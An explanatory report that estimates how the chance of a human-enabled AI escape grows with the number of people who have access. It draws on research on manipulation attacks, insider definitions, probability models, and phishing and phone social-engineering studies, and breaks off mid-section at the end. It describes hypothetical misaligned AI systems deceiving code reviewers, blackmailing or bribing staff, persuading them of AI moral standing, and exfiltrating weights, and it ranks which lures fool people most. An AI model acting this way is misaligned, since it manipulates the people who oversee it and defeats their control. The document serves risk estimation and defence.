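# How the risk that someone lets an AI system escape grows with the number of people who have access

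## What is being estimated: an AI system let out by a person with access

Companies that develop advanced AI systems run them on computers they control. Staff decide which networks a system can reach, keep records of what it does, and can shut it down. A system might escape this control through a flaw in the software. It might also escape through a person, because some of the people who work around it can give it access that it cannot get on its own. In a *human-enabled escape*, an AI system gets outside its developer's control because a person with access, knowingly or not, does something that lets it out.

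The clearest case involves the system's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a full copy can run the model. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, pointed out that using a stolen copy takes only some computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, whereas producing the weights takes vast computing power, training data and research. An engineer might instead only grant the system a network connection or higher privileges, and the system could then copy the weights itself.

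We want to estimate the chance that at least one person helps an AI system escape, given that the system tries. How likely it is to try is a separate question. The chance that someone helps depends on how readily people comply and how many people have access, and the number with access is harder to determine than it sounds.

### Escape through people and escape through software

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the threat. It considers a company that uses its own newest model internally, for research and for help with decisions, so the model talks to staff all day. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users, could use those conversations to influence employees to act in ways that serve the model and harm the company. The paper distinguishes this from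 direct technical exploits because the model targets human judgement in order to use the authority that employees already hold.

Real attempts could mix technical and human means. If a system writes code with a hidden flaw and misleads the reviewer about what the code does, the escape is human-enabled. The flaw is technical, but the escape required the reviewer's approval, which the system got by deception. If the system instead finds an old hole in a firewall and goes through it, the escape is technical. An engineer once configured the firewall badly, but nobody acted on the system's prompting, so there is no rate of human compliance to measure. The estimate also excludes theft by an employee who copies the weights to sell to a rival with no encouragement from the system, because that theft would be just as likely if the system never tried to escape.

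Security specialists have long treated people as one way in among many. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal model weights includes human routes throughout. It lists social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access, alongside password cracking, and it includes vendors with access to information under supply-chain attacks. Bribes and extortion have their own category. RAND had human attackers in mind, from lone hackers to intelligence services, but an AI system could exploit the same employees. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the catalogue agreed fairly closely about how feasible the various digital attacks are. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their answers on bribery, extortion and similar methods varied widely. Expert opinion is therefore a weak substitute for measured rates on the human routes, which are the ones that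 matter here.

### Three kinds of help

Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into deception, persuasion and incentivisation, according to what the manipulator does. Classifying cases by what the person with access knows when they act is more useful for estimating rates, though the two methods mostly produce the same groups.

Deception leads to *unwitting help*, in which the person does not know that their action lets the system out. Explicit deception relies on false statements. For example, an engineer might run a script that the system described as a routine backup but that sends the weights to an outside server. In implicit deception, the system gives true reasons for a request but omits the one consequence that would have changed the engineer's mind. The techniques Dassanayake and colleagues list include impersonation, invented emergencies, and false information that people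 find credible because it draws on details of their own workplace.

With *persuaded help*, the person knows what the action does and has come to believe that it is right. The arguments may look valid on their merits (rational persuasion) or may exploit social, emotional and cognitive biases (non-rational persuasion). In one example from Dassanayake and colleagues, an employee becomes convinced that the system has moral standing and is therefore entitled to freedoms that the safety rules deny it. They take no position on whether such claims about AI welfare could be true; in either case, the employee acts in good faith and the system gets out. They also describe a slower version, in which a system earns trust through useful safety research, presents each request for broader access as a way to speed that research up, and gathers advocates who think they are making AI safer.

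*Recruited help* comes from a person who knows what the action does and acts for reward or under threat. Dassanayake and colleagues call the use of rewards inducement and the use of threats coercion. A system could blackmail an employee with compromising facts that the employee confided over many conversations or that the system pieced together from public information. It could also promise a future payoff. Frontier companies attract ambitious people, and Dassanayake and colleagues suspect that a small fraction of them might trade away security for extreme personal gain. If so, the expected number of such people with access grows with the total number who have it.

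The method an AI system uses does not always match the kind of help it gets. An employee who gives in to forged blackmail material has been deceived about the threat but knows what the action does, so the help is recruited. Someone who frees a system after reading invented evidence of its suffering gives persuaded help, though on false premises. In another of the paper's scenarios, researchers give a system access to its own weights because it has argued that this will improve safety evaluations. They know which permission they are granting but not that it will lead to a copy on someone else's server, so their help is unwitting.

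These borderline cases need care because the three kinds of help probably differ in frequency by orders of magnitude, which a single combined rate would hide. For example, a person who would never knowingly free an AI system may still click on the wrong link when busy.

The older field of personnel security has a similar vocabulary. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They describe insiders partly by how deliberate the act is and how far someone else directs it. Unwitting help is heavily directed but hardly deliberate, while persuaded and recruited help are both directed and deliberate. Two of their observations matter for counting the people with access. Most known insiders turned after joining the organisation, so checks at hiring miss most of them. Insiders also typically pick up more access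 than their role gave them, so a list of who can do what becomes outdated. Martin and Mercer also apply the word "insider" to AI systems that have trusted access. By that usage, a human-enabled escape involves two insiders, the AI system and the person it influences.

### Who has access

"People with access" sounds like one list. In practice several lists overlap, and their lengths differ enormously.

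The list of people who talk to the system is the longest. An *exposed person* is anyone the AI system can communicate with, directly or through others. Dassanayake and colleagues expect this group to include people in many roles and at many levels of seniority within a company. It can also include many people outside the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that roughly 50,000 people had access to its models through human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate their answers. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, and over eleven months they generated about 133 million exchanges.

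Few of those 50,000 could release an AI system. A manipulator who wants one released needs a *permission holder*, someone whose account, key or approval allows a step that escape requires. Permission holders include people who approve changes to code and networks. Anthropic (2026) lists security controls that it was planning in October 2024, including mandatory review of production code, security-team review of infrastructure changes, and a strict approval process for software that staff install on their machines. Each of these controls stops a careless or malicious employee from acting alone, but it also creates a permission holder who can approve the request.

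The number of people who can copy a model's weights is, or can be, much smaller than the number who can use the model. RAND observed that many more staff need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, and that most uses of the weights don't require unrestricted read access. A developer can therefore let hundreds of researchers run experiments on a model while allowing only a handful to copy its weights.

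Finally, some people with access aren't employed by the developer. Developers run their models partly in cloud companies' data centres, where the cloud companies' technicians and administrators maintain the machines that process the weights. Developers also hire contractors for many other tasks. These people may not appear on the developer's own access lists.

An estimate should count the people whom the system can reach and who could also help it escape. A contractor who can chat with the model but change nothing adds little to the risk, and a data-centre technician who never chats with it adds nothing until a message from it arrives. More people can come to meet either condition over time. A system that can send email, or can get one employee to forward a request to another, reaches people who never talk to it. People can also gain permissions they were not meant to have. The Next Web reported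 that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model from software, and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was among Anthropic's most capable, and the path stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights, but people on the longest list had gained a permission that nobody meant to give them.

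### Who counts as an insider

A dispute over Anthropic's security commitments shows how much a headcount can depend on one definition. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic committed to making certain models "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including corporate espionage teams and internal employees. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

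The footnote left open who counts as an insider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude, and some of their staff can access machines that process its weights. If those people are insiders, the footnote excludes many of them from the commitment. If they are not, Anthropic had promised protection against espionage teams at the companies that own the hardware. A critic publicly raised this problem with Anthropic and argued that the company was probably violating its own policy. The critic roughly estimated that readers of the policy had taken the excluded group to be 50 to 100 people, while the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000.

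An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" naturally covers people with authorised access wherever they work, but that the access in question was to the weights themselves. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. On that reading, cloud staff who could physically reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights still counted among the attackers Anthropic's security was meant to stop, and the employee believed the company was well protected against them. Another defender of the company's position argued that competently built cloud systems give operators no way into customer data, even from inside the building. The critic was unconvinced, citing a long history of successful attacks by people with unlimited access to hardware, but lowered the estimate to hundreds of people with both opportunity and motive, or perhaps only tens.

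The two sides were arguing about whether a company had kept a promise, but estimating the risk of escape requires knowing how many people could carry out a step that releases the system, either by choice or because someone fooled them into it. Authorisation is a poor guide to that number. A technician without it may be able to extract data from a running machine, while an executive who has it may not know how to move several terabytes unnoticed. Physical access is also a poor guide, since turning a server rack into a usable copy of a model takes skill, time and probably some help. The number of people who could do all of this alone is most likely well below the thousands, though only the companies can count them.

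The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company narrowed the commitment. The standard was aimed mainly at the misuse of unguarded models by large numbers of people, for instance to build biological weapons, and the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model did not much affect that risk. Stolen weights were also mostly irrelevant to the other threat it considered, sabotage by AI systems inside the company. This reasoning is reasonable for those two threats, but it does not apply to human-enabled escape, where a single copy in the wrong place is enough. Limiting access to a few people is reassuring there only if each of them is very unlikely to let the system out.

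Anthropic has since replaced the disputed text. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) attributes the change partly to the difficulty of meeting the highest security requirements without help from governments and other developers. In the July 2026 version, the recommendations for the most advanced systems cover threats from malicious employees and contractors, up to and including the chief executive. The company's own plans include monitoring for concerning behaviour by insiders, a term that now explicitly includes AI systems.

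### The chance that at least one person helps

Suppose that n people can each release the system alone. Let p be the *compliance rate*, the chance that one person does what the manipulator wants in one attempt. Each person then refuses with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all n refuse is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Either everybody refuses or at least one person helps, so:

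P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and there are 10 people, the chance that all refuse is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance that somebody helps. That chance passes 50% at 69 people and reaches 63% at 100. With 100 people, the average number of helpers is one, but help is not certain, because sometimes two or three people help and 37% of the time nobody does.

| Compliance rate (p) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | People needed for a 50% chance |
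|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 6,932 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 |

Entries with the same product n × p are nearly equal, so the probability depends mainly on that product. While the product is well below 1, the probability is roughly n × p and grows in proportion to the number of people. Above 1, the probability rises more and more slowly, and by 3 it has nearly levelled off, at about 95%. With p at 1%, the first person adds 1 percentage point to the risk, the 101st adds 0.37 of a point, and the 301st adds 0.05.

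Shortening an access list may therefore barely lower the risk, depending on p. If p is 0.01%, cutting the list from 1,000 people to 500 nearly halves the risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%. If p is 1%, the same cut lowers the risk only from nearly 100% to 99.3%, and getting it below 10% would mean cutting the list to ten people.

The formula rests on four assumptions, none of which is quite true.

The first is that everyone has the same compliance rate. People differ, so the exact version multiplies together each person's chance of refusing. For a given average rate, differences between people can only raise the overall risk. If one person in a hundred is certain to help and the rest never would, the average is 1% and the risk is 100%, but the formula gives 63%. Milder differences matter much less. With ten people, one at 10% and nine at zero, the risk is 10% instead of 9.6%.

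Independence is the second, and it fails whenever one convincing story or one falsified screen takes in several people together.

The formula also assumes one attempt per person. RAND cautions that its own feasibility scores likewise describe a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely. With m independent attempts on each person, the exponent becomes n × m, so approaching ten people ten times each is equivalent to approaching a hundred people once. But second attempts are rarely independent of first ones, because a person who has refused once may be on guard and the manipulator may have learned something from the refusal.

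Lastly, the formula assumes that nobody reports the system's attempts to persuade them. In reality, a person it approaches may report the attempt, and one report could end the campaign before the system reaches the next person. The formula therefore overstates the risk wherever staff report quickly and the organisation acts on their reports.

### Rare acts and years of access

Testers can measure how often tricks work as a compliance rate per attempt, by sending a thousand messages and counting how many work. For people who knowingly betray their trust, investigators learn only of occasional cases, and at best they can divide the number of cases by the number of *person-years*, where one person-year is one person having access for one year.

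The same reasoning still works. Cut each year into very short slices, so that the chance of an act in any one slice is the yearly rate times the length of the slice. Multiply together the chances that nothing happens, over every slice and every person. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−rate × people × years), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Therefore:

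P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−rate × people × years)

For small probabilities this agrees closely with the basic formula (at p = 1% and 100 people it gives 63.2% instead of 63.4%). Time counts in the same way as headcount, so if the rate stays constant, 75 people with access for ten years pose the same risk as 750 people with access for one year.

The dispute over who counts as an insider matters most when knowing help is rare. Suppose the narrow reading covers 75 people and the broad one 2,500, each for one year, with rates chosen purely for illustration. At one act per 10,000 person-years, the risk is 0.75% on the narrow reading and 22% on the broad one, so 33 times as many people carry about 30 times the risk. At one act per 1,000 person-years, the figures are 7.2% and 92%, a factor of 13. At one per 100, they are 53% and practically 100%, less than a factor of two. The definition hardly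 matters at that rate because even the short list is already unsafe.

### When one person is not enough

Both formulas assume that each person counted can release the system without help. Whether they can depends on the *access structure*, the rule that determines which sets of people can perform an action together. If everyone on a list can copy the weights without help, any set that includes at least one of them can do so.

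If the weights are behind two locks, and an engineer has one key and a security officer has the other, both must comply for the AI system to get out. If each has a probability p of 1% of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that both comply is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If either could let the system out alone, the chance that at least one complies would be 1.99%, about 200 times as high.

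Anthropic's planned controls had roughly this form, with authorisation by more than one party and no standing high-privilege access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to complete a prompt from a hardware authentication device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. If 20 engineers can make such a request and 5 other people can approve one, a sufficient set must contain at least one of each. At p = 1%, the chance of at least one compliant engineer is 18.2%, the chance of at least one compliant approver is 4.9%, and the chance of both is 0.89%. If any of the same 25 people could act alone, the chance of a sufficient set would be 22%.

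The 0.89% figure assumes that the approver decides independently of the engineer. That assumption is doubtful, because approvers tend to approve sincere requests from colleagues, even deceived ones. If they approve everything, the risk goes back up to 18%.

The rule also has to cover every route to the weights, including those the developer does not run. Suppose ten technicians at a cloud host could each copy the weights alone, again at p = 1%. Each technician is then a sufficient set of one, and the total risk rises from 0.89% to 10.4%, almost all of it from the technicians.

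## Rates of being tricked by a message: phishing simulations

The risk that ten technicians at a cloud host add depends on how often a person in their position would do what a manipulator wants. The best measurements of unwitting help come from research on *phishing*, the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or run harmful software. Many organisations send fake phishing emails to their own employees and record how they respond. Researchers have analysed several of these simulations, some with more than ten thousand participants. The participants were busy with their ordinary jobs, as the staff of an AI company would be.

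### Clicks, harmful acts and reports

A fake phishing email usually contains an attached file or a link to a fake website. The organisation can count how many people opened the message, clicked, or reported it to the security team. It can also count how many typed a password into the fake site or enabled macros, which are small programs inside a document that can install other software. Most published figures are click rates, because clicks are the easiest to record.

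Click rates are a poor measure of how often people help an attacker unwittingly. Following a link can do damage by itself if the website exploits a flaw in the browser, but an attacker often needs the person to do something more. Someone who clicks but closes the odd login page that appears has given away very little. Typing in a password completes the act the attacker wanted, and the person does it without knowing what it is for, just like an engineer who runs a "backup" script that secretly copies a model's weights. The compliance rate p should therefore come from completed harmful acts where studies have measured them, and the click rate is best treated as an upper limit.

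Reports also give the *reporting rate* (r), the chance that one approached person alerts the organisation. It can't be calculated from p, because most people who receive a phishing email neither comply nor report it. They delete it, ignore it or never see it.

### Fifteen months at one company

The most informative experiment ran from July 2019 to October 2020 at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun helped to design it and analysed the results in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021). The company picked 14,733 employees at random and sent each eight different fake phishing emails at random times. Five emails linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. The researchers counted clicks and "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password or enabling macros.

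Of the 117,864 emails, 5.67% led to a click and 4.14% to a dangerous action. Over eight emails, 32.1% of the participants clicked at least once and 25.4% took a dangerous action at least once. The simple formula, which treats the emails as eight independent attempts at 4.14% each, gives 28.7% for dangerous actions. The actual figure is slightly lower because some people fell for several emails while others, many of them protected by warnings, fell for none.

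The warnings matter a great deal for reading these figures. The company had divided the participants at random into three groups of nearly equal size. One group received the emails as they were. A second saw a short banner above each email, cautioning that it looked suspicious, and a third saw a longer banner that listed the reasons. Dividing the published counts by the number of emails each group received gives these rates:

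| Group | Clicked | Took a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Short warning | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Detailed warning | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The headline figure of 4.14% is therefore an average across everyone, including the two thirds who saw warnings. The rate in the group without warnings is a better guide to how often an AI system would trick staff. Mail software adds a warning banner when it finds something wrong with the sender or the link, and a message from the company's own model, in a channel that staff use every day, would probably not trigger one.

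A developer could put a banner on everything its models write, but it shouldn't expect a threefold reduction. People get used to warnings that appear too often. The company in the experiment also put banners only on its fake phishing emails and not on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so some participants may have learned that a banner meant a test, as Lain and colleagues acknowledge.

### How other workplaces compare

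Four other field studies give comparable figures:

- Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre, through eight months of fake emails in 2023.
- Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, each of whom received one email.
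- Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at a US research university. Their paper is recent, but the emails went out between 2016 and 2020.
- Gordon, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, pooled 95 older campaigns from six institutions.

| Workplace | Emails | Clicked | Completed a harmful act | Reported |
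|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and finance company, 2019–20 | 117,864 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| US university, 2016–20 | 192,840 | 12.5% | 3.0% (some campaigns only) | 5.6% |
| UC San Diego Health, 2023 | about 148,000 | 12.7% | not measured | not measured |
| US financial technology firm, 2024–25 | 12,511 | 10.4% | not measured | 9.6% |
| Six US health care institutions, 2011–18 | 2,971,945 | 14.2% | not measured | not measured |

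Average click rates in all five rows fall between 10% and 14% if we count only the unwarned group from the first company. Some of that agreement is luck, since each average depends on which emails an organisation chose to send. Among the six health care institutions, the typical campaign's click rate was 7.4% at one site and 30.7% at another.

Only two of the studies measured what happened after the click, and their results differ. At the logistics and finance company, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. At the university, the rate for submitted passwords was about a quarter of the click rate. The company's ratio is too high because it missed some clicks, as it could not detect someone who opened an attachment without enabling macros. It also didn't check whether the passwords people typed were real. The university's two rates aren't directly comparable, because the password rate covers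 only the campaigns that asked for a password, while the click rate covers all 17. Together, the results suggest that between a quarter and three quarters of clicks lead to a dangerous action.

### The choice of lure

The biggest source of variation, which averages hide, is the story in the email, or *lure*. Ho and colleagues tested ten lures on the same workforce, and the most effective worked 17 times as often as the least effective. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for each of two emails that appeared to come from the IT department, one about a suspended account and the other about a stolen password. Between 9% and 10% clicked on notices about shared documents and a new building evacuation plan. The rate was 18.6% for a supposed speeding ticket, 27.7% for a new dress code, and 30.8% for an updated policy on vacation and sick leave.

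One plausible explanation is that employees have learned to distrust password alerts, whereas reading a new leave policy is a normal part of work. Rozema and Davis's results fit this explanation. They graded their emails with the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that combines the number of visible warning signs with how well the email's premise matches the recipient's job. People clicked on 7.0% of the emails rated easy to spot, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones, which had few warning signs and a believable premise.

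The topic alone doesn't determine the rate, however. In the older data from Gordon and colleagues, emails about IT had the highest median click rate of three categories, at 18.6%, compared with 12.2% for office matters. Staff may have become warier of IT alerts since then, or those particular emails may have been better written.

The lure most relevant to an AI company comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which tested 31 email templates on a little over 1,300 employees, including engineers, at 20 subsidiaries of a European digital holding company. Success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, counting any unsafe action, including a click, as a success. The most successful template was a notification from Jira, a program that software teams use to track tasks, telling recipients by name that someone had mentioned them. Only two of the 30 groups of employees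 received it, or roughly 90 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly a half. A personalised request for a "quick approval", the kind of request a permission holder deals with all day, succeeded 10.6% of the time. That estimate is more reliable because the email went to 20 groups.

A manipulator that can see which lures work can choose those, so it will trick people more often than a test programme does on average. The test programmes also left out some of the nastier lures. Managers at the financial technology firm asked the researchers to exclude distressing subjects such as family emergencies. The logistics and finance company planned a "CEO fraud" message, in which an attacker poses as a senior executive, but cancelled it after it caused confusion.

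### Technical staff

There is little evidence that the staff of an AI developer, who are largely technical, would be harder to trick. Lain and colleagues sorted participants by how they used computers at work. Those who mostly used one specialised program, such as a shop's sales software, fell for the most emails. Office workers who used computers all day fell for fewer, but they did not do significantly better than people who hardly used a computer. The researchers suggest that people who rarely deal with email may be more suspicious of the emails they get.

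Their group of heavy computer users also mixed IT staff with marketers and accountants, and they caution that the results may not apply to software engineering companies. Results for security specialists would be especially useful here, but they are largely missing from the data. Tóth and colleagues excluded the IT security department because its members might have known about the tests. Gordon and colleagues dropped several campaigns aimed at small groups, such as information security professionals, because they wanted results for general staff.

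There is also reason to doubt that expertise helps much. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, concluded that even the most susceptible employees fall for phishing more from inattention than from lack of knowledge. An engineer who understands phishing well can still approve something without reading it properly.

Technical staff may differ from other employees more in how often they report fake emails than in how often they fall for them. At the logistics and finance company, heavy computer users reported 22% of the fake emails they received, compared with 10.2% for people who rarely used computers and 7.6% for users of specialised programs. An AI developer might therefore hope for a higher r than most companies have, but it has little basis for assuming a much lower p.

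### Whether training lowers the rate

A common form of phishing training shows people a lesson right after they fall for a fake email. Lain and colleagues tested this by sending half of the participants to a training page, which they could leave at any time, and showing the other half nothing. The half with training went on to take more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155), and more of them clicked on two or more emails (801 against 647).

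Answers to a questionnaire suggest one possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 employees approached completed the questionnaire. The evidence for the difference in behaviour is much stronger because it comes from a large randomised comparison.

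Later experiments found effects close to zero. At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training with a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, far smaller than the 29-point gap between the most and least effective lures. More than half of the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

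Rozema and Davis found no overall benefit from lectures or interactive exercises. Trained employees clicked on 10.5% of emails and untrained ones on 9.8%. Some evidence suggested that training helped against the hardest lures, but the untrained group had only 462 people, spread over three levels of difficulty.

The studies with more favourable results have weaker designs. Tóth and colleagues report that mandatory lessons halved successful attacks within six months, but they describe no untrained comparison group. Gordon and colleagues found that click rates fell as institutions ran more campaigns, but they had no control group. Lures vary so much that a fall over time may only mean the later emails were less convincing. Companies that sell phishing training also claim that it works, but the industry report that Lain and colleagues checked contained no controlled experiment.

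Lain and Jost's findings may reconcile some of these results. They found that training helps slightly, but as a periodic reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the content. Hydari and colleagues, by contrast, found that the design of the lesson matters. At their university, falling for one email made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to fall for the next, but the effect nearly disappeared when the lesson had an emotional framing and clearly explained how to report phishing. They attribute most repeat clicking to stable differences between people.

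A developer estimating p should not lower its estimate because it has trained its staff. Training may reduce p by a percentage point or two, or not at all.

### How many people report, and how fast

Employees at the logistics and finance company could use one button to report a suspicious email, and participants reported 11,035 of the simulated phishing emails, or 9.4%. They kept reporting them for the full 15 months. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

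Lain and colleagues extrapolate that an attack on 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, at least one of them in the first five minutes "with high probability". That phrase is a little too strong for eight reports. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that early, the chance of an early warning is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25. The company had also sent its emails at scattered times, so nobody observed how staff would react to a real attack with many identical messages arriving at once.

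A report helps only if it comes before the harm. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 email templates that drew both clicks and reports, and the first report came before the first click on nine of them. A roughly even split makes sense at a firm where about as many people reported as clicked. The median report arrived after 21 minutes. A security team would have to act almost at once to benefit, and a single click may be enough for an AI system that needs only one approval.

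Reporting is also concentrated among a minority of people. At the university, people who had reported one fake email reported the next one 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. At the logistics and finance company, 6% of those who took a dangerous action and received no training page immediately reported the email that had fooled them.

False alarms were manageable. Of the reports, 68% were accurate, and although more than 21,000 people had the button, automatic checks left IT staff about one and a half emails a day to examine.

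### What fails to transfer to an AI system

All of these rates describe one email to one person, usually written for thousands of recipients at once. An AI system that works with an engineer every day could refer to that engineer's project, colleagues and deadlines, answer questions, and try again with a better story. Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, tested much cruder tailoring at an Italian hospital with over 6,000 staff, and found people much more likely to act on a customised phishing email than on a general one. Language models can now write tailored messages cheaply.

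Many phishing emails also fail only because the recipient doesn't read them. In the first campaign at the Italian hospital, 64% of staff did not open the general message. At the university, recipients opened about 35% of the emails in campaigns that tracked this. Tracking misses some readers, but if that figure is roughly right, the click rate among people who read the message was closer to one in three than one in eight. The rate among readers is the more relevant one here, because an engineer who has just asked a model for help will read the answer.

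Other differences suggest the opposite, that phishing rates overstate the risk. Typing a password takes seconds and feels routine, whereas letting out an AI system might require a person to run an unfamiliar program, change a network rule or obtain a colleague's approval. Each extra step gives the person a chance to notice that something is wrong. A stolen password may also be useless if the account requires a physical security key, which is why Ho and colleagues recommend such keys over more training. If a developer uses them, a manipulator must get someone to do something harder than typing a password.

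Employees in these studies also knew that their organisations ran tests, which probably made them more careful and the measured rates too low. But a test carries no real consequences, and some people may click more freely at work because they trust the IT department to catch anything serious. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Staff at an AI company might similarly mistake a real escape attempt for one of the company's own safety exercises.

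### A range for the compliance rate

If a request looks routine and one person can carry it out quickly, a defensible range for p is 1% to 20% per attempt, with a middle value of about 5%.

The middle value lies between the two direct measurements of completed harmful acts without added warnings, 3.0% at the university and 7.6% in the unwarned group at the logistics and finance company. (Nothing suggests that the university added warnings to its emails, but some may have had them.) The ends of the range come from the lures at UC San Diego Health. If between a quarter and three quarters of clicks lead to the harmful act, the weakest lure, with a 1.8% click rate, implies a p of 0.5% to 1.4%, and the strongest, with a 30.8% click rate, implies 8% to 23%.

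Most of the width of this range comes from the choice of lure, and the rest comes from not knowing how many clicks turn into harmful acts. Sampling error adds almost nothing, since the studies cover hundreds of thousands of emails, so another large study of average click rates would barely narrow the range. A test that gave AI developers' own staff realistic requests from a model, and recorded whether they carried them out, would narrow it considerably.

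The low end of the range applies to a clumsy request or one that mail software flags, and the high end to a manipulator that has found a story the staff believe. The rate could fall below 1% for an act that needs several unusual steps, or exceed 20% for a well-tailored request from a trusted system, but phishing simulations can't confirm either possibility.

By the basic formula for people who can each release the system alone, the chance that somebody does so reaches 50% with 69 people if each has a 1% chance of releasing it, 14 people at 5%, and four at 20%.

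## Rates of being talked into something: social-engineering tests by phone and in person

A test in which someone talks to the target resembles an AI system conversing with staff more closely than a phishing email does.

### How an authorised test works

In an authorised test, an organisation asks outsiders to attack it, and only a few of its managers know in advance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such tests for operators of critical infrastructure. CISA (2023) describes a three-month test in 2022 that a large organisation requested. The testers looked up employees' names and addresses and sent tailored emails to seven of them. They built a rapport with some of the seven through further emails, then invited them to an online meeting. The invitation led to a page where one button downloaded a harmful file and another ran it. Two of the seven fell for it.

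CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) reports another test, in which testers sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee ran the harmful files, but a technical control unknown to the testers kept the testers out of the network. Across the two tests, 3 of 20 people (15%) complied, and only two of those three gave the testers any access. With so few people, the true compliance rate could be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

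That is still probably higher than the rate of about 5% for mass phishing, and live conversation seems to raise the rate further. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that people on the phone feel pressed to respond quickly and have less time to think than they would with an email. A tester can also pick a story that suits the target's job and change it when the target hesitates. But part of the gap comes from how the rates are calculated. Phishing rates include everyone who received the message, even the many who never opened it, while telephone rates usually include only people who picked up.

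Comparing recorded calls with live ones gives some idea of what a live caller adds. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) describes a test of ten versions of a fake recorded call on 3,000 people at a university. According to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), 3.7% may have typed in their Social Security numbers. The most effective version seemed to come from the employer's system and mentioned an approaching payday, and 10.3% fell for it. Even a tailored recording can't answer questions or calm doubts, and live callers have done several times better, though with different requests.

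### Passwords by telephone

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Its auditors ran much the same telephone test three times. They posed as the IT helpdesk, said they needed help with a network problem, and asked employees to change their passwords temporarily to one the caller suggested. In August 2001, 71 of 100 employees agreed. TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) reports that 35 of 100 agreed in December 2004, and its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2007) reports that 61 of 102 agreed in the third test.

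IRS rules forbade staff to reveal a password to anyone, whatever that person's position, or to accept a new one that didn't come in a sealed envelope. All employees had to acknowledge these rules before they got access, and again every year. Some of the 35 who complied with the caller in 2004 said they hadn't known the rules. Others wanted to help the helpdesk, or were having network trouble that day and found the call believable. Some searched the agency's directory for the caller's name, failed to find it, and changed their passwords anyway. A few hesitated until their managers told them to go ahead.

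The rate may have been low in 2004 partly because the IRS held a Computer Security Awareness Week that ended on 3 December, and the auditors called that same month. If employees later forgot the lessons, that would also help explain why the rate was back at 60% by 2007, but TIGTA didn't test this.

In 2007 only eight of the 102 employees raised the alarm by notifying TIGTA's investigators. In 2004 the auditors planned to finish all their calls within a day or two, and the agency warned all staff within two days after the last call. An attacker working at that speed would have had the passwords before the warning went out.

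### Software and office keys at a Dutch university

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) measured how quickly a warning loses its effect. Four students telephoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente, from doctoral candidates to associate professors. Following a fixed script, they told each researcher that his or her computer was sending spam, and asked the researcher to download and run a program. Some departments had received a leaflet about scams one or two weeks earlier, and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify all requests.

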